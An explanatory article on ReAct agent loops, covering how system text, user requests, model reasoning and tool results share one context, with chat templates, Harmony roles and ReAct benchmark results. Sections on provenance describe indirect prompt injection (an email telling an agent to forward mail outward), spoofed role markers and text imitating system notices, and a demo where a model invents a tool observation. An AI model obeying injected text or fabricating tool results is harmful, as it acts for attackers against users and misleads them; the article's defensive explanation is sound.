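# ReAct loops: how reasoning, tool results and user instructions come to share one context

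## What is a ReAct loop?

A ReAct loop is a way of running a language model so it can use tools to work through a task. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool (such as a web search), reads the result and reasons again, until it gives an answer. Each piece of reasoning, tool call and result is added to the end of a single text, and the model receives the whole text as input at each step. The name comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) and combines "reason" and "act". The loop has since become common engineering practice. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same loop at the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

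As a side effect of this design, the user's request, the model's own notes and text written by strangers end up in the same context, and the model uses all of it to decide what to do next.

### The model and the program around it

A language model takes a text and continues it. It reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The context is all the text the model gets when it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, and as Bolin notes, both input and output count towards that limit.

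The model keeps nothing between calls. If a program sends a question and then sends only a follow-up, the model no longer has the original question. Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *Using the Messages API*, therefore tells them to send the full conversation every time. A beta option now lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation briefly so that developers don't have to resend it, but the model still works only from its context. When an agent at step 9 seems to remember step 3, it is rereading step 3 in that context.

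A model can only write text. It can produce the words "search for High Plains", but those words don't run a search on their own. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, finds the request in the model's output, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Bolin explains that in Codex, each call to the model ends in either a message for the user or a request for a tool, and the harness repeats this process until it gets a message.

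A harness can be just a few dozen lines of code, like the one Willison wrote in *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. It has three tools: a Wikipedia search, a search of his blog and a calculator. How much harm the model's output can do depends on what the harness does with it. Willison's calculator, for example, passes whatever the model wrote to a Python function that evaluates any expression, which he flags as dangerous.

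### The definition

Yao and colleagues start from the standard picture of an agent in an environment. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ from a set of possible actions $A$. It chooses according to a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action in light of the context so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

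An agent can struggle to choose the right action when that action depends indirectly on the context. In one example from the ReAct paper, an agent makes three searches for a question but answers it wrong, because getting from the results to the answer takes several inferences and the agent has nowhere to work through them. Another agent, in a text game set in a household, keeps trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that doesn't contain one.

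Their remedy is to enlarge the set of actions to $\hat{A} = A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of language. The agent may now do anything it could do before, or it may write any text it likes. Yao and colleagues call an action from $L$ a thought. A thought leaves the environment alone, so no observation comes back, and its only effect is on the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A thought adds only the model's own words to the context, while a search adds both the request and the result returned from outside the model. The thought affects the next action because that action depends on $c_{t+1}$, which includes the thought. For example, after writing "I still need the elevation", the model is more likely to search for the elevation.

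However, $L$ is unlimited, so an agent that had to learn from scratch which sentences are useful to write would never finish. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time that was already good at language. They did not change its weights, but gave it a handful of worked examples in the prompt.

The formula uses different symbols for observations ($o$) and actions ($a$), but the model receives both in a single run of text, where typed labels distinguish them.

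### The original format

For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page does not exist. *Lookup* returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like Ctrl+F in a browser. *Finish* submits an answer. One test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two or more Wikipedia passages to answer. The prompt contained six questions with solutions the researchers had written by hand, followed by the new question. Each line began with a label and a number: "Thought 1:", "Action 1:", "Observation 1:", then "Thought 2:" and so on.

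One of the six asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. In condensed form the solution runs:

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area its eastern sector reaches, then that area's elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | Mountain building in and around Colorado |
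| 2 | No mention of the eastern sector; look it up | Lookup[eastern sector] | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search[High Plains] | The name covers two separate regions |
| 4 | The one in the United States, then | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | That answers the question | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | |

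The table contains most of the vocabulary. A thought is reasoning text that the model writes for its own later use and that changes nothing outside the context. An action is a tool call or other output that the harness carries out in the world, and an observation is the text a tool returns. One row is a turn, a single round of the three. The full sequence of turns in a task is a trajectory. (Usage varies. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply as one turn, and that can take in hundreds of tool calls.)

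The model doesn't have to write a thought every turn. A task in ALFWorld, a household game, can take an expert more than 50 steps, and there Yao and colleagues let the model write a thought only where one seemed useful. In the code that Yao released for GPT-3 (*ReAct Prompting*, 2023), the harness sends every line the model writes to the game. If the line begins with "think:", the harness replaces the game's reply with "OK.", which keeps the text alternating between the agent's lines and the game's.

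### Stopping the model before it invents a result

A model that continues text does not automatically stop after writing an action. In all six solved examples, an observation immediately follows each search, so the most likely continuation of a new search is also an observation. The model will write one itself, such as a plausible sentence about the High Plains, without retrieving any text.

The harness prevents this with a stop sequence, a string that ends the model's output just before the string would appear. In Yao's code for HotpotQA, a turn goes as follows.

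1. The harness sends the whole prompt so far, with "Thought 1:" (or whatever number the turn has) at the end, and sets a new line beginning "Observation 1:" as the stop sequence.
2. The model writes a thought and an action. Its output breaks off where the observation would begin.
3. The harness splits the output at the "Action 1:" label. If the label is missing, it keeps the opening line as the thought and calls the model again for the action alone.
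4. The harness runs the action, writes the real result after "Observation 1:", adds the whole turn to the prompt and starts the next one.

If seven turns go by without an answer, the harness submits a blank.

A stop sequence gives fairly narrow protection, because it matches one exact string and doesn't prevent the model from inventing a fact in a thought. Willison's program doesn't set one. He instructs the model to write the word PAUSE after an action. In one of his sample runs, the question is whether Simon (Willison) has been to Madagascar. The blog search returns a post in which he mentions adding a museum in Antananarivo to a website about niche museums. The retrieved passage mentions no visit, but a further line labelled "Observation" states that he has visited the museum, and the model answers that he has been to Madagascar. Given the order in which the code prints things, the model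 must have written that extra observation. This was GPT-3.5 in a quick demonstration, and current interfaces carry tool calls and results in separate structured fields, but it shows that the label "Observation" doesn't guarantee that the text came from a tool.

### Forerunners

Reasoning and acting both existed as separate techniques before ReAct. Chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced earlier in 2022, gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The model takes no actions, so it works only from what it learned in training, and an early factual error can carry through to the answer. Yao and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "a static black box".

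*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by browsing, using actions but no thoughts. The model could search Bing, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or finish. Any other text counted as an invalid action, which used up one of the permitted steps and did nothing else, so writing a thought would have wasted a step. Each step began with a fresh context containing a written summary of the situation and the text of the current page, and the model lost anything from earlier steps that the summary left out. In the original kind of ReAct loop, a web page that the model opened in turn 2 is still in its context in turn 7. WebGPT's training also used about 6,000 human demonstrations, whereas ReAct's HotpotQA prompt contained six worked examples.

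The feedback part of the loop came from robotics. SayCan, a robot planner from 2022, chooses each step by multiplying the probability the language model assigns to a skill by a separate value function's estimate of the robot's chance of carrying it out. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) points out that SayCan then assumes the step worked. If the gripper drops the block, the language model gets no report of it. The *Inner Monologue* system added reports to the prompt as the robot worked: whether the last step had succeeded, which objects were in view, and how a person had answered the model's questions. This put human instructions, sensor output and the model's plan in a single text some months before ReAct.

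Yao and colleagues say ReAct builds on *Inner Monologue*, which was, as far as they know, the first closed loop of this kind. They also argue that its monologue does not really consist of thoughts, because it covers only the state of the environment and what remains to be done. That seems a little harsh, since Huang and colleagues added chain-of-thought reasoning in one tabletop experiment to keep the model's account of its goals consistent with what the robot had achieved. The clearer difference is in scope. ReAct lets the model write thoughts about anything, and Yao and colleagues used the same method for trivia questions, fact-checking, a household game and online shopping, where it beat acting without thoughts.

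### Who wrote what

Provenance means who actually wrote a piece of text, regardless of how it is labeled. In a ReAct loop, the label can easily differ from the provenance, and sometimes people make them differ on purpose. Yao and colleagues took a failing run of the household game, deleted a false sentence from one of the model's thoughts and added hints to a later one. The model then changed course and completed the task. The edited lines still appeared in the context as the model's own thoughts. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, earlier turns under Claude's name need not have come from Claude. Willison's program labels every tool result as a message from the user, so a sentence from Wikipedia reaches the model under the user's label.

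Trusted text comes from someone with authority over the agent, such as the developer who wrote its instructions or the user who set the task. Untrusted text, such as a web page or an incoming email, is text that someone without that authority could have written. Accuracy does not affect whether text is trusted. The sentence about the High Plains is untrusted even if it is correct, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

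In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in material the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the others to an outside address. The harness adds that message to the context as an observation, like any other, and the model continues from there. The attack is called indirect because the agent's own tool call brings in the instruction, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent.

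In their ethics statement, Yao and colleagues mention the danger that a model connected to the outside world could look up private or inappropriate information or take harmful actions, so they limited theirs to Wikipedia and a mock shop where it could not buy anything. They don't list hostile text returned in an observation as a danger, and with their tools it could have done little beyond spoiling an answer. Such text could do more harm in Codex, which has a tool that runs commands on the user's own computer.

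## What does the model's context contain at each step?

The whole loop fits in eight lines of pseudocode.

```
context = [system text, tool definitions, user's request]
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    append output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    result = run the tool call
    append result to context
```

Real code looks much the same. The program in OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a tutorial for the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, keeps a list named `context`. Neither version sorts the text by author.

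### An invoice in four calls

Suppose a clerk asks an agent whether the invoice that a paper supplier emailed matches the purchase order. The developer's standing instructions (the system text) and the tool definitions take up 2,000 tokens, and the clerk's request takes up 40. The agent can search the mailbox, open a message and its attachments, and fetch an order from the company's purchasing system. In each of three turns, the model writes a thought and a tool call that total 160 tokens.

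At the first call the model reads 2,040 tokens. It writes that it has to find the invoice, and requests a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The search returns 600 tokens containing the sender, subject line and opening words of several messages. At the second call the model therefore reads 2,800 tokens, and it asks to open the message that looks right. That message and its invoice come to 3,000 tokens. At the third call the model reads 5,960 tokens, finds an order number on the invoice and requests that order, which is 4,000 tokens long. At the fourth call it reads 10,120 tokens, compares the invoice with the order, and writes that the supplier has billed for 60 boxes where the order has 50. It requests no more tools, so the loop ends.

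| Text, in order | Tokens | Running total | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System text and tool definitions | 2,000 | 2,000 | The developer |
| Request | 40 | 2,040 (call 1) | The clerk |
| Thought and mailbox search | 160 | 2,200 | The model |
| Search results | 600 | 2,800 (call 2) | Anyone who has emailed the clerk; the mail program adds dates and layout |
| Thought and request to open a message | 160 | 2,960 | The model |
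| Message and invoice | 3,000 | 5,960 (call 3) | The supplier, or somebody posing as the supplier |
| Thought and request for the order | 160 | 6,120 | The model, which copied the order number from the invoice |
| Purchase order | 4,000 | 10,120 (call 4) | The clerk's colleagues, who pasted in product descriptions from the supplier's catalogue |

By the fourth call, observations make up 75% of the context, and the clerk's words make up 0.4%, down from 2% at the first call. The model processes 20,920 tokens over the four calls because it goes through the whole context each time. OpenAI bills developers for the earlier tokens on every call, even when its servers store the conversation.

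The search results and the invoice together contain 3,600 tokens of untrusted text, about 36% of what the model reads at the last step. The purchase order is harder to classify as trusted or untrusted. Only staff can write to the purchasing system, but the colleague who pasted in a product description included some of the supplier's words. The tool's name identifies the program that delivered a text, but it may not reliably indicate who wrote it.

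The model's own lines also contain some outside material. The order number in the third tool call came from the invoice, so if the supplier had printed a different number, the agent would have fetched a different order. Somebody outside the company therefore chose part of the agent's action, although this is how the task is supposed to work and no attack is involved.

### From a list to one run of tokens

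A harness usually stores the context as a list of messages, each with a role tag that identifies its source as the system, the user, the model or a tool. The model only takes a sequence of tokens as input, so a rule called a chat template converts the list into one. The template takes the messages in order and puts special tokens around each as markers. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used library for running open models, states, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens".

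The markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. Mistral's own version puts a marker before and after each user message, while Zephyr-7B starts each message with a marker for the speaker. These models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A marker works only because the developers trained that particular model on text containing it, so other models won't necessarily recognise it.

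The template also ends the sequence with the markers that open an assistant message, so the model continues by writing a reply. Hugging Face warns that if the harness leaves these markers out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Yao's code for the original ReAct does the same in plain text by ending the prompt with "Thought 1:".

A harness can also write the first few words of the reply itself, which is called prefilling. Hugging Face's example starts the reply with the opening characters of a JSON record (a standard data format), so the model has to continue in that format. For some open reasoning models, a harness can prefill the reasoning as well, and the model continues a thought it didn't begin. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject a request that ends in a partly written reply. For older messages in the history,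 OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface, says that those with the assistant role "are presumed to have been generated by the model". The harness sends the history, so this is true only if the harness hasn't altered those messages or added its own.

### Roles and channels in Harmony

Harmony is the format that OpenAI published for its open gpt-oss models. OpenAI modeled its structure on the Responses API, which developers use to access OpenAI's hosted models. Anyone who runs their own copy of gpt-oss can inspect the complete token sequence.

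Every Harmony message has some content and a header that names one of five roles. A system message holds the model's identity, the date, how much reasoning the model should do and any built-in tools. A developer message holds the instructions and the definitions of the developer's own functions, so it contains what most people mean by a "system prompt". The 2,000 tokens at the start of the invoice task would therefore be split across two messages. The remaining roles are user, assistant (the model) and tool.

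OpenAI also gives an order of authority for cases where instructions conflict:

system > developer > user > assistant > tool

Under this order, the clerk's 40 tokens outrank the 7,600 tokens of observations, and tool output ranks below even the model's own writing. The purchase order and the invoice share the bottom rank, since both came from tools. The format only attaches the tags, and whether the model follows the order depends on how OpenAI trained it.

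The assistant's messages also carry a channel, which marks what they are for:

- *analysis* holds the model's reasoning. OpenAI advises developers to keep it from users, because it hasn't trained this text to the same safety standards as the answers.
- *commentary* holds calls to the developer's functions, and now and then a short plan for the user to read.
- *final* holds the answer.

Calls to the browser and Python tools that OpenAI trained the models on are an exception, and normally go out on the analysis channel.

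In Harmony, the second turn of the invoice task would start with the model writing a thought on the analysis channel. The model would then write a message on the commentary channel, addressed to the function that opens emails, with the email's ID as the argument, and end it with a special token that means "call". The harness would stop the model there and run the function. It would then add a message with the function's name in the header, where the role normally goes, and the 3,000 tokens of email and invoice as the content. To continue, it would open a new assistant message and call the model again.

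The "call" token serves the same purpose as the stop sequence in Yao's code. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to end its output with this token, or with a different one once it has finished its answer.

### Tool results inside a user message

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains that Anthropic's interface puts tool calls inside assistant messages and tool results inside user messages, with no separate tool role. Each message consists of typed blocks. When Claude requests a tool, its message contains a tool-use block with an ID. The harness runs the tool and sends back a user message containing a tool-result block with the same ID.

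The tool result must come right after the call and before any other text in its message, or the interface returns an error. Text from the user may follow it. A single user message can therefore contain 3,000 tokens from the supplier and then one sentence from the clerk, distinguished only by block type. If the developer searches the logs for the role "user", the results will include the supplier's invoice along with the clerk's messages.

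Anthropic's servers convert the developer's list of messages into the tokens Claude reads, and a message labeled "user" in the list won't necessarily have the same tag in the token sequence. Anthropic says that tool results look like user messages in the interface, but that from the model's perspective the whole tool loop is a single assistant turn.

| Text | Role in Harmony | Place in Claude's interface | Who wrote it |
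|---|---|---|---|
| System text and tool definitions | System and developer | System prompt and tool list | The developer; in Harmony, OpenAI fixes the line on the model's identity |
| Request | User | User message, text block | The clerk |
| Thought | Assistant, analysis channel | Assistant message, thinking block | The model |
| Tool call | Assistant, commentary channel | Assistant message, tool-use block | The model |
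| Invoice | Tool | User message, tool-result block | The supplier |
| Purchase order | Tool | User message, tool-result block | The clerk's colleagues |

The last two rows have the same labels in both interfaces, despite their different authors.

OpenAI's Responses API takes tool results as a separate type of entry, linked to the tool call by an ID, but it treats a plain string as a user message. A developer who pastes the invoice straight into the prompt instead of using the mailbox tool therefore labels the supplier's text as a user message, which is two ranks above a tool result in Harmony's order.

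Ordinary tools sometimes return instructions that the model needs to follow. Anthropic encourages developers to write error messages that include what Claude should try next, and gives the example of retrying after 60 seconds. An agent that ignored everything in a tool result that looks like an instruction would be bad at recovering from errors. The model has to work out which instructions in a tool result belong to the task the user set, because a tag on the whole result doesn't distinguish between them.

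### Real markers and imitations

A tokenizer converts text into tokens, which are numbers from a fixed vocabulary. Harmony reserves a few of these numbers for its markers. For example, 200006 opens a message, 200008 separates the header from the content, and 200007 closes the message. OpenAI's sample output for a simple sum begins 200005, 35644, 200008. The first number marks a channel, the second is the ordinary word "analysis", and the third opens the content.

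Role and channel names are ordinary words, so an email can contain the word "developer". The word acts as a role tag only in a header, after the reserved number that opens a message.

Outside text normally can't contain that reserved number. The invoice reaches the harness as characters, which a well-built harness converts only into ordinary tokens before placing the reserved numbers around them. If the supplier had typed the exact characters that the manual uses to represent a marker, the tokenizer would split them into several ordinary tokens, such as punctuation and a word. They would look like the marker on a screen, but the model would receive different numbers.

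This protection depends on the order of the steps. Hugging Face's library can also produce the whole chat as one string, markers included, for the developer to tokenize later. In that string, a marker that the template inserted is identical to the same characters in an email. A tokenizer that recognises markers will convert both into the reserved number unless the harness has cleaned the email first.

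Even a harness that gets this right can't stop outside text from imitating other parts of the context. An email may contain a line that reads like a system notice, or a paragraph in the style of the model's own reasoning. Such text needs no special tokens, since it arrives as ordinary words inside a tool result. The model can use the real markers around that result to tell where the text came from, but how much weight it gives them depends on its training.

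Genuine notices can also appear beside tool results. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive an update after every tool call on how much of the context window remains. Neither the developer nor the user writes that update. Anthropic's servers also add the developer's thinking settings to the prompt. The table for the invoice task therefore slightly oversimplifies the context of a hosted model, because the company that runs the model may add its own text.

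### Which reasoning stays in the context

In the original ReAct loop, every thought stays in the context until the task ends. Current reasoning models write their thoughts into separate blocks or channels, so a harness or the model provider's servers can easily remove them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want developers to keep the model's reasoning while a tool loop is running. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, tells developers to send back all reasoning, tool calls and tool results since the last user message. Anthropic requires them to return each thinking block complete and unmodified along with the tool result. So at the fourth call of the invoice task, the model still has its earlier reasoning in context.

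The number of thoughts in the context depends on the model and its settings. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* compares two ways of handling a question that needs a calculator and then a database. In one, Claude thinks at the start and makes the second tool call without thinking again. In the other, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking, Claude also thinks after each tool result, as a ReAct agent does. Interleaved thinking is automatic on every Claude model that supports adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model decides when and how much to think.

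The rules differ once the model has answered and the user sends a new message.

| Models | Reasoning from earlier requests |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss | The harness should drop it |
| OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.6 | Dropped by default |
| GPT-5.6 | Kept by default |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, Haiku up to 4.5 | Dropped |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models | Kept by default |

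Dropping the reasoning shifts the balance of the context a little further toward observations. Say that 120 of the 160 tokens in each turn of the invoice task were thought, and that the clerk follows up by asking whether the paper has arrived. Under the gpt-oss rule, the next call omits the 360 tokens of thought from the three turns, along with any reasoning that led up to the answer, but keeps all 7,600 tokens of observations. If the model had noted in a thought that the sender's address looked odd but left that out of its answer, the next call would still include the email but not the note.

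OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards keeping more of the model's earlier reasoning in context. OpenAI said in its tutorial for o3 and o4-mini that it trained these models to do their best without the reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* now recommends keeping that reasoning when the goals and assumptions of a task stay the same from turn to turn, and dropping it when it no longer matters. OpenAI also lists the feature in its guide to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's older page on context windows describes its servers as always stripping earlier thinking, but this is no longer true of its recent models.

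The developer usually can't read the reasoning that stays. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, together with an encrypted copy of the full text. When the harness sends the thinking block back, Anthropic's servers decrypt the copy and put the original reasoning into the context. Some recent Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching, and these come back as thinking blocks too. So a log of everything the harness sent and received doesn't show exactly what was in the model's context.

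Encryption also makes the reasoning harder to tamper with. Yao and colleagues could redirect their agent by editing its thoughts, because a thought was a line in the prompt. Anthropic's servers now check that Claude generated each thinking block. On the newest models they also check what came before the block, so the request can fail if the developer's code changes the system text, the tool definitions or an earlier message. The documentation doesn't describe any check on whether a tool result is true, and it's hard to see how there could be one. If the invoice contains a false statement and Claude repeats it in a thought, the thought will still pass the check because Claude wrote it.

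Tool results don't always stay in the context either, and some never enter it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes ways to clear old tool results and thinking blocks from the history. GPT-5.6 can write a program that calls several tools, processes their results and returns only the outcome. For the invoice task, such a program might fetch both documents and return only the lines that differ, so most of the 7,000 tokens would never reach the model. OpenAI recommends ordinary tool calls when each result may change what the model does next.

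Dropping a model's reasoning in the middle of a task can make it perform much worse. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules. Its standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and removed the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and older history was summarised instead of cut. The model also wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

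OpenAI was testing its own model, and the headline comparison changes both settings at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning. The company does say that when it kept the reasoning but had not yet added the summaries, the model spent less time thinking before each move and got better at learning as it played. Its 2025 tutorial reports a much smaller gain from including the reasoning items, about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The tasks may partly explain the difference. A coding agent that loses its reasoning can open the files again, but a player who has worked out the rules of a strange game may have recorded them only in that reasoning.

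## Why does alternating reasoning with tool use solve more tasks?

Alternating reasoning with tool use can help because a thought lets the model work out what a result means and what to do next, while a result gives it facts that it would otherwise have to supply from memory. But in one of the original experiments, ReAct did worse than a model that reasoned without tools, and later researchers have disputed how much the thoughts contributed in another experiment.

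### Help in both directions

Yao and colleagues call the two directions "reason to act" and "act to reason". The invoice task contains both.

At the third call, the context holds a long email and an invoice, and the right next step is to fetch one particular order. A model that acts without writing thoughts has to choose the correct tool call directly from those 3,000 tokens. If it first writes "the invoice gives an order number, so fetch that order and compare the quantities", that thought nearly determines the action. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so writing a thought also lets it do more computation before it chooses an action.

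In their worked examples, Yao and colleagues used thoughts to split a question into searches, pull the relevant fact out of a passage, do simple arithmetic, reword a failed search and put together the final answer. In the household game, they also used thoughts to keep track of finished steps and suggest likely locations for an object.

Observations also help the model reason. A model without tools can't see the order, so however long it reasons about whether the invoice matches, it can only decline to answer or make up a quantity. Once the order is in the context, the model can reason from the 50 boxes listed there. If it had assumed that the supplier's figure was right, it can now correct that mistake.

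This only works if text from outside can change what the model does next. An attacker's text enters through the same opening.

### Questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on two tasks whose answers are in Wikipedia. On HotpotQA, the model had to answer a question, and its answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference. On FEVER, it had to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to tell. The model received no passages with the question or claim, so it had to remember the facts or look them up.

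To measure how much reasoning and acting each contributed, Yao and colleagues wrote full ReAct solutions for the examples in the prompt (six for HotpotQA, three for FEVER) and then deleted parts of them. Removing the thoughts left examples of acting alone, and removing the searches and results left examples of reasoning alone, which is chain-of-thought prompting. They also tried a majority vote, in which the model reasons through the same question 21 times with some randomness and the most common answer is used.

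| Method | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, majority vote | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote first, ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct first, majority vote if it gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised the score by about 2 points on both FEVER and HotpotQA. Adding tools to reasoning raised the FEVER score by 4.6 points but lowered the HotpotQA score by 2. On HotpotQA, ReAct also did slightly worse than answering immediately.

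Yao and colleagues explain the FEVER result by noting that a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail, so looking the detail up helps. On HotpotQA, the search tool was probably part of the problem, because they had deliberately made it much weaker than the retrieval systems of the time. The limit of seven turns doesn't seem to have mattered, since only 0.84% of the runs with a correct answer used all seven.

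The two combinations did best. The first starts with the majority vote and switches to ReAct if fewer than half the samples agree, which suggests that the model doesn't know the answer. The second starts with ReAct and switches to the vote if ReAct runs out of turns. Either one needed only three to five samples to match the majority vote with 21 samples. The model's memory and Wikipedia evidently covered somewhat different questions. Systems trained specifically for these tasks still scored far higher, with 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER.

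### What went wrong in 200 runs

To find out how ReAct and reasoning alone differed on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labeled 200 trajectories by hand. For each method, they drew 50 trajectories with a correct answer and 50 with a wrong one, then sorted the wrong answers by cause.

| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | n/a |
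| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answer that didn't match the reference wording | 29% | 28% |

Both methods got a little over 70% of all questions wrong, so the two columns are comparable. With tools, none of the failures came from invented facts, but about three times as many came from faulty reasoning.

The model frequently kept repeating its previous thought and action. The researchers counted this as faulty reasoning and suspected that it happened because the model always picked the most probable next token. They also thought that the fixed order of thought, action and observation limited how flexibly the model could reason. A useless search result often disrupted its reasoning, and it had trouble recovering.

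When the model reasoned alone, 14% of its correct answers relied on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% with ReAct. Excluding these answers from the overall scores suggests that reasoning alone got 25.3% of all questions right for sound reasons, and ReAct 25.8%. The samples are too small for this half-point difference to mean anything, but the higher overall score of reasoning alone on HotpotQA may come mostly from lucky answers.

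### Longer tasks

Thoughts made a bigger difference in tasks with many steps. The ALFWorld test consists of 134 household games of six types, such as heating an object or examining one under a lamp. For each type, Yao and colleagues annotated three solved games with thoughts and made six prompts, one for each ordered pair of games. They deleted the thoughts to make matching prompts for acting alone. ReAct won 71% of the games with its best prompt and 48% with its worst, while acting alone won 45% with its best. An earlier agent trained on 100,000 expert games for each task type won 37%.

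ReAct's average over the six prompts was lower, at 57%. It won 33% to 90% more games than the matching prompts without thoughts, or 62% more on average, which implies that acting alone won roughly 35% of them.

The results for the separate task types are closer, probably because the researchers took the best prompt for each type separately. The simple averages across types are 75% for ReAct and 64% for acting alone, and the methods tied at 41% in games that involve two objects. ReAct is ahead either way, but the right examples seem to make up for much of what acting alone lacks.

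According to Yao and colleagues, the model without thoughts failed to break its goal into steps or lost track of the state of the house. They also tried the narrower kind of thought found in *Inner Monologue*, and with the best prompt of this kind, the model won 53% of games. It often misjudged whether it had finished a step and had no thoughts about where an object might be. The narrower thoughts did better only in the cleaning games. This suggests that the content of the thoughts matters, not just their presence.

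The other long task was WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent might have to buy a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140. With one worked example in the prompt, PaLM-540B bought a fully suitable product for 30.1% of 500 requests when it acted without reasoning steps and for 40.0% with ReAct. Two earlier agents trained on human demonstrations succeeded about 29% of the time, and human experts 59.6%.

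On average, the product had 66.6% of the requested features, up from 62.3%. This rise was smaller, so the thoughts may have helped mainly with the last details. In one run, the user wanted a space-saving bench for the living room, and the model reasoned that an option measuring 39 by 18 by 18 inches would do.

### Was it the thoughts or the examples?

In Yao's ALFWorld prompts, both worked examples showed the same type of task as the game that followed. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether this resemblance explained the results better than the thoughts did. They varied the examples but kept the games and the loop the same. They ran two GPT-3.5 models on all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60, ten of each type.

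| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6% | 44.7% | 23.3% | 56.6% |
| All thoughts moved to the start | 46.6% | 61.9% | 43.3% | 50% |
| Thoughts replaced with an irrelevant stock phrase | 30% | 41% | 36.6% | 30% |
| Failed actions, with no advice on what to do next | 43.3% | 47% | 50% | 53.3% |
| One example of a different task type | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 60% |
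| Both examples of a different task type | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 6.6% |

Moving all the thoughts to the start of each example raised the GPT models' scores by 17 to 20 points. Replacing the thoughts with an irrelevant stock phrase did the GPT models little harm and seemed to help GPT-4. But when both examples showed a different type of task from the one being tested, every model won fewer than 7% of its games. Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the alternation nor the content of the thoughts explains ReAct's performance, and that the models were mostly imitating examples that resembled the task.

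The part about resemblance is convincing. Some of the collapse may occur because the original prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so examples of putting objects away don't show the model the command for heating one. But that doesn't explain the results of two further tests. With examples of putting one object somewhere, GPT-3.5-Instruct won 9% of the games that asked for two objects, against 52% with matching examples. With examples of heating an object, which include picking it up and placing it, the model won none of the games that only asked it to put an object somewhere, down from 18%.

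This weakness also appears without alternation. With all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples showed a different type of task from the one it had to solve. The problem seems to be teaching these models a task through a couple of examples, regardless of where the thoughts are placed.

The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. Verma and colleagues didn't run Yao's prompts for acting alone, so they can't show that thoughts add nothing. They changed only the examples, so the models could still write thoughts during the game and still received an observation after every action. Claude 3 Opus, which did best with the original prompt, dropped from 56.6% to 30% when the stock phrase replaced the thoughts in the examples, a difference of 16 games out of 60, which is too large to attribute to chance.

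GPT-4 won far fewer games than the older PaLM-540B had in Yao's tests, which is also odd. Verma and colleagues see this as another sign that ReAct is brittle, though the format may just have suited chat models badly. The models they tested were also poor at acting on their own thoughts. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct chose an invalid next action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 80% of the time.

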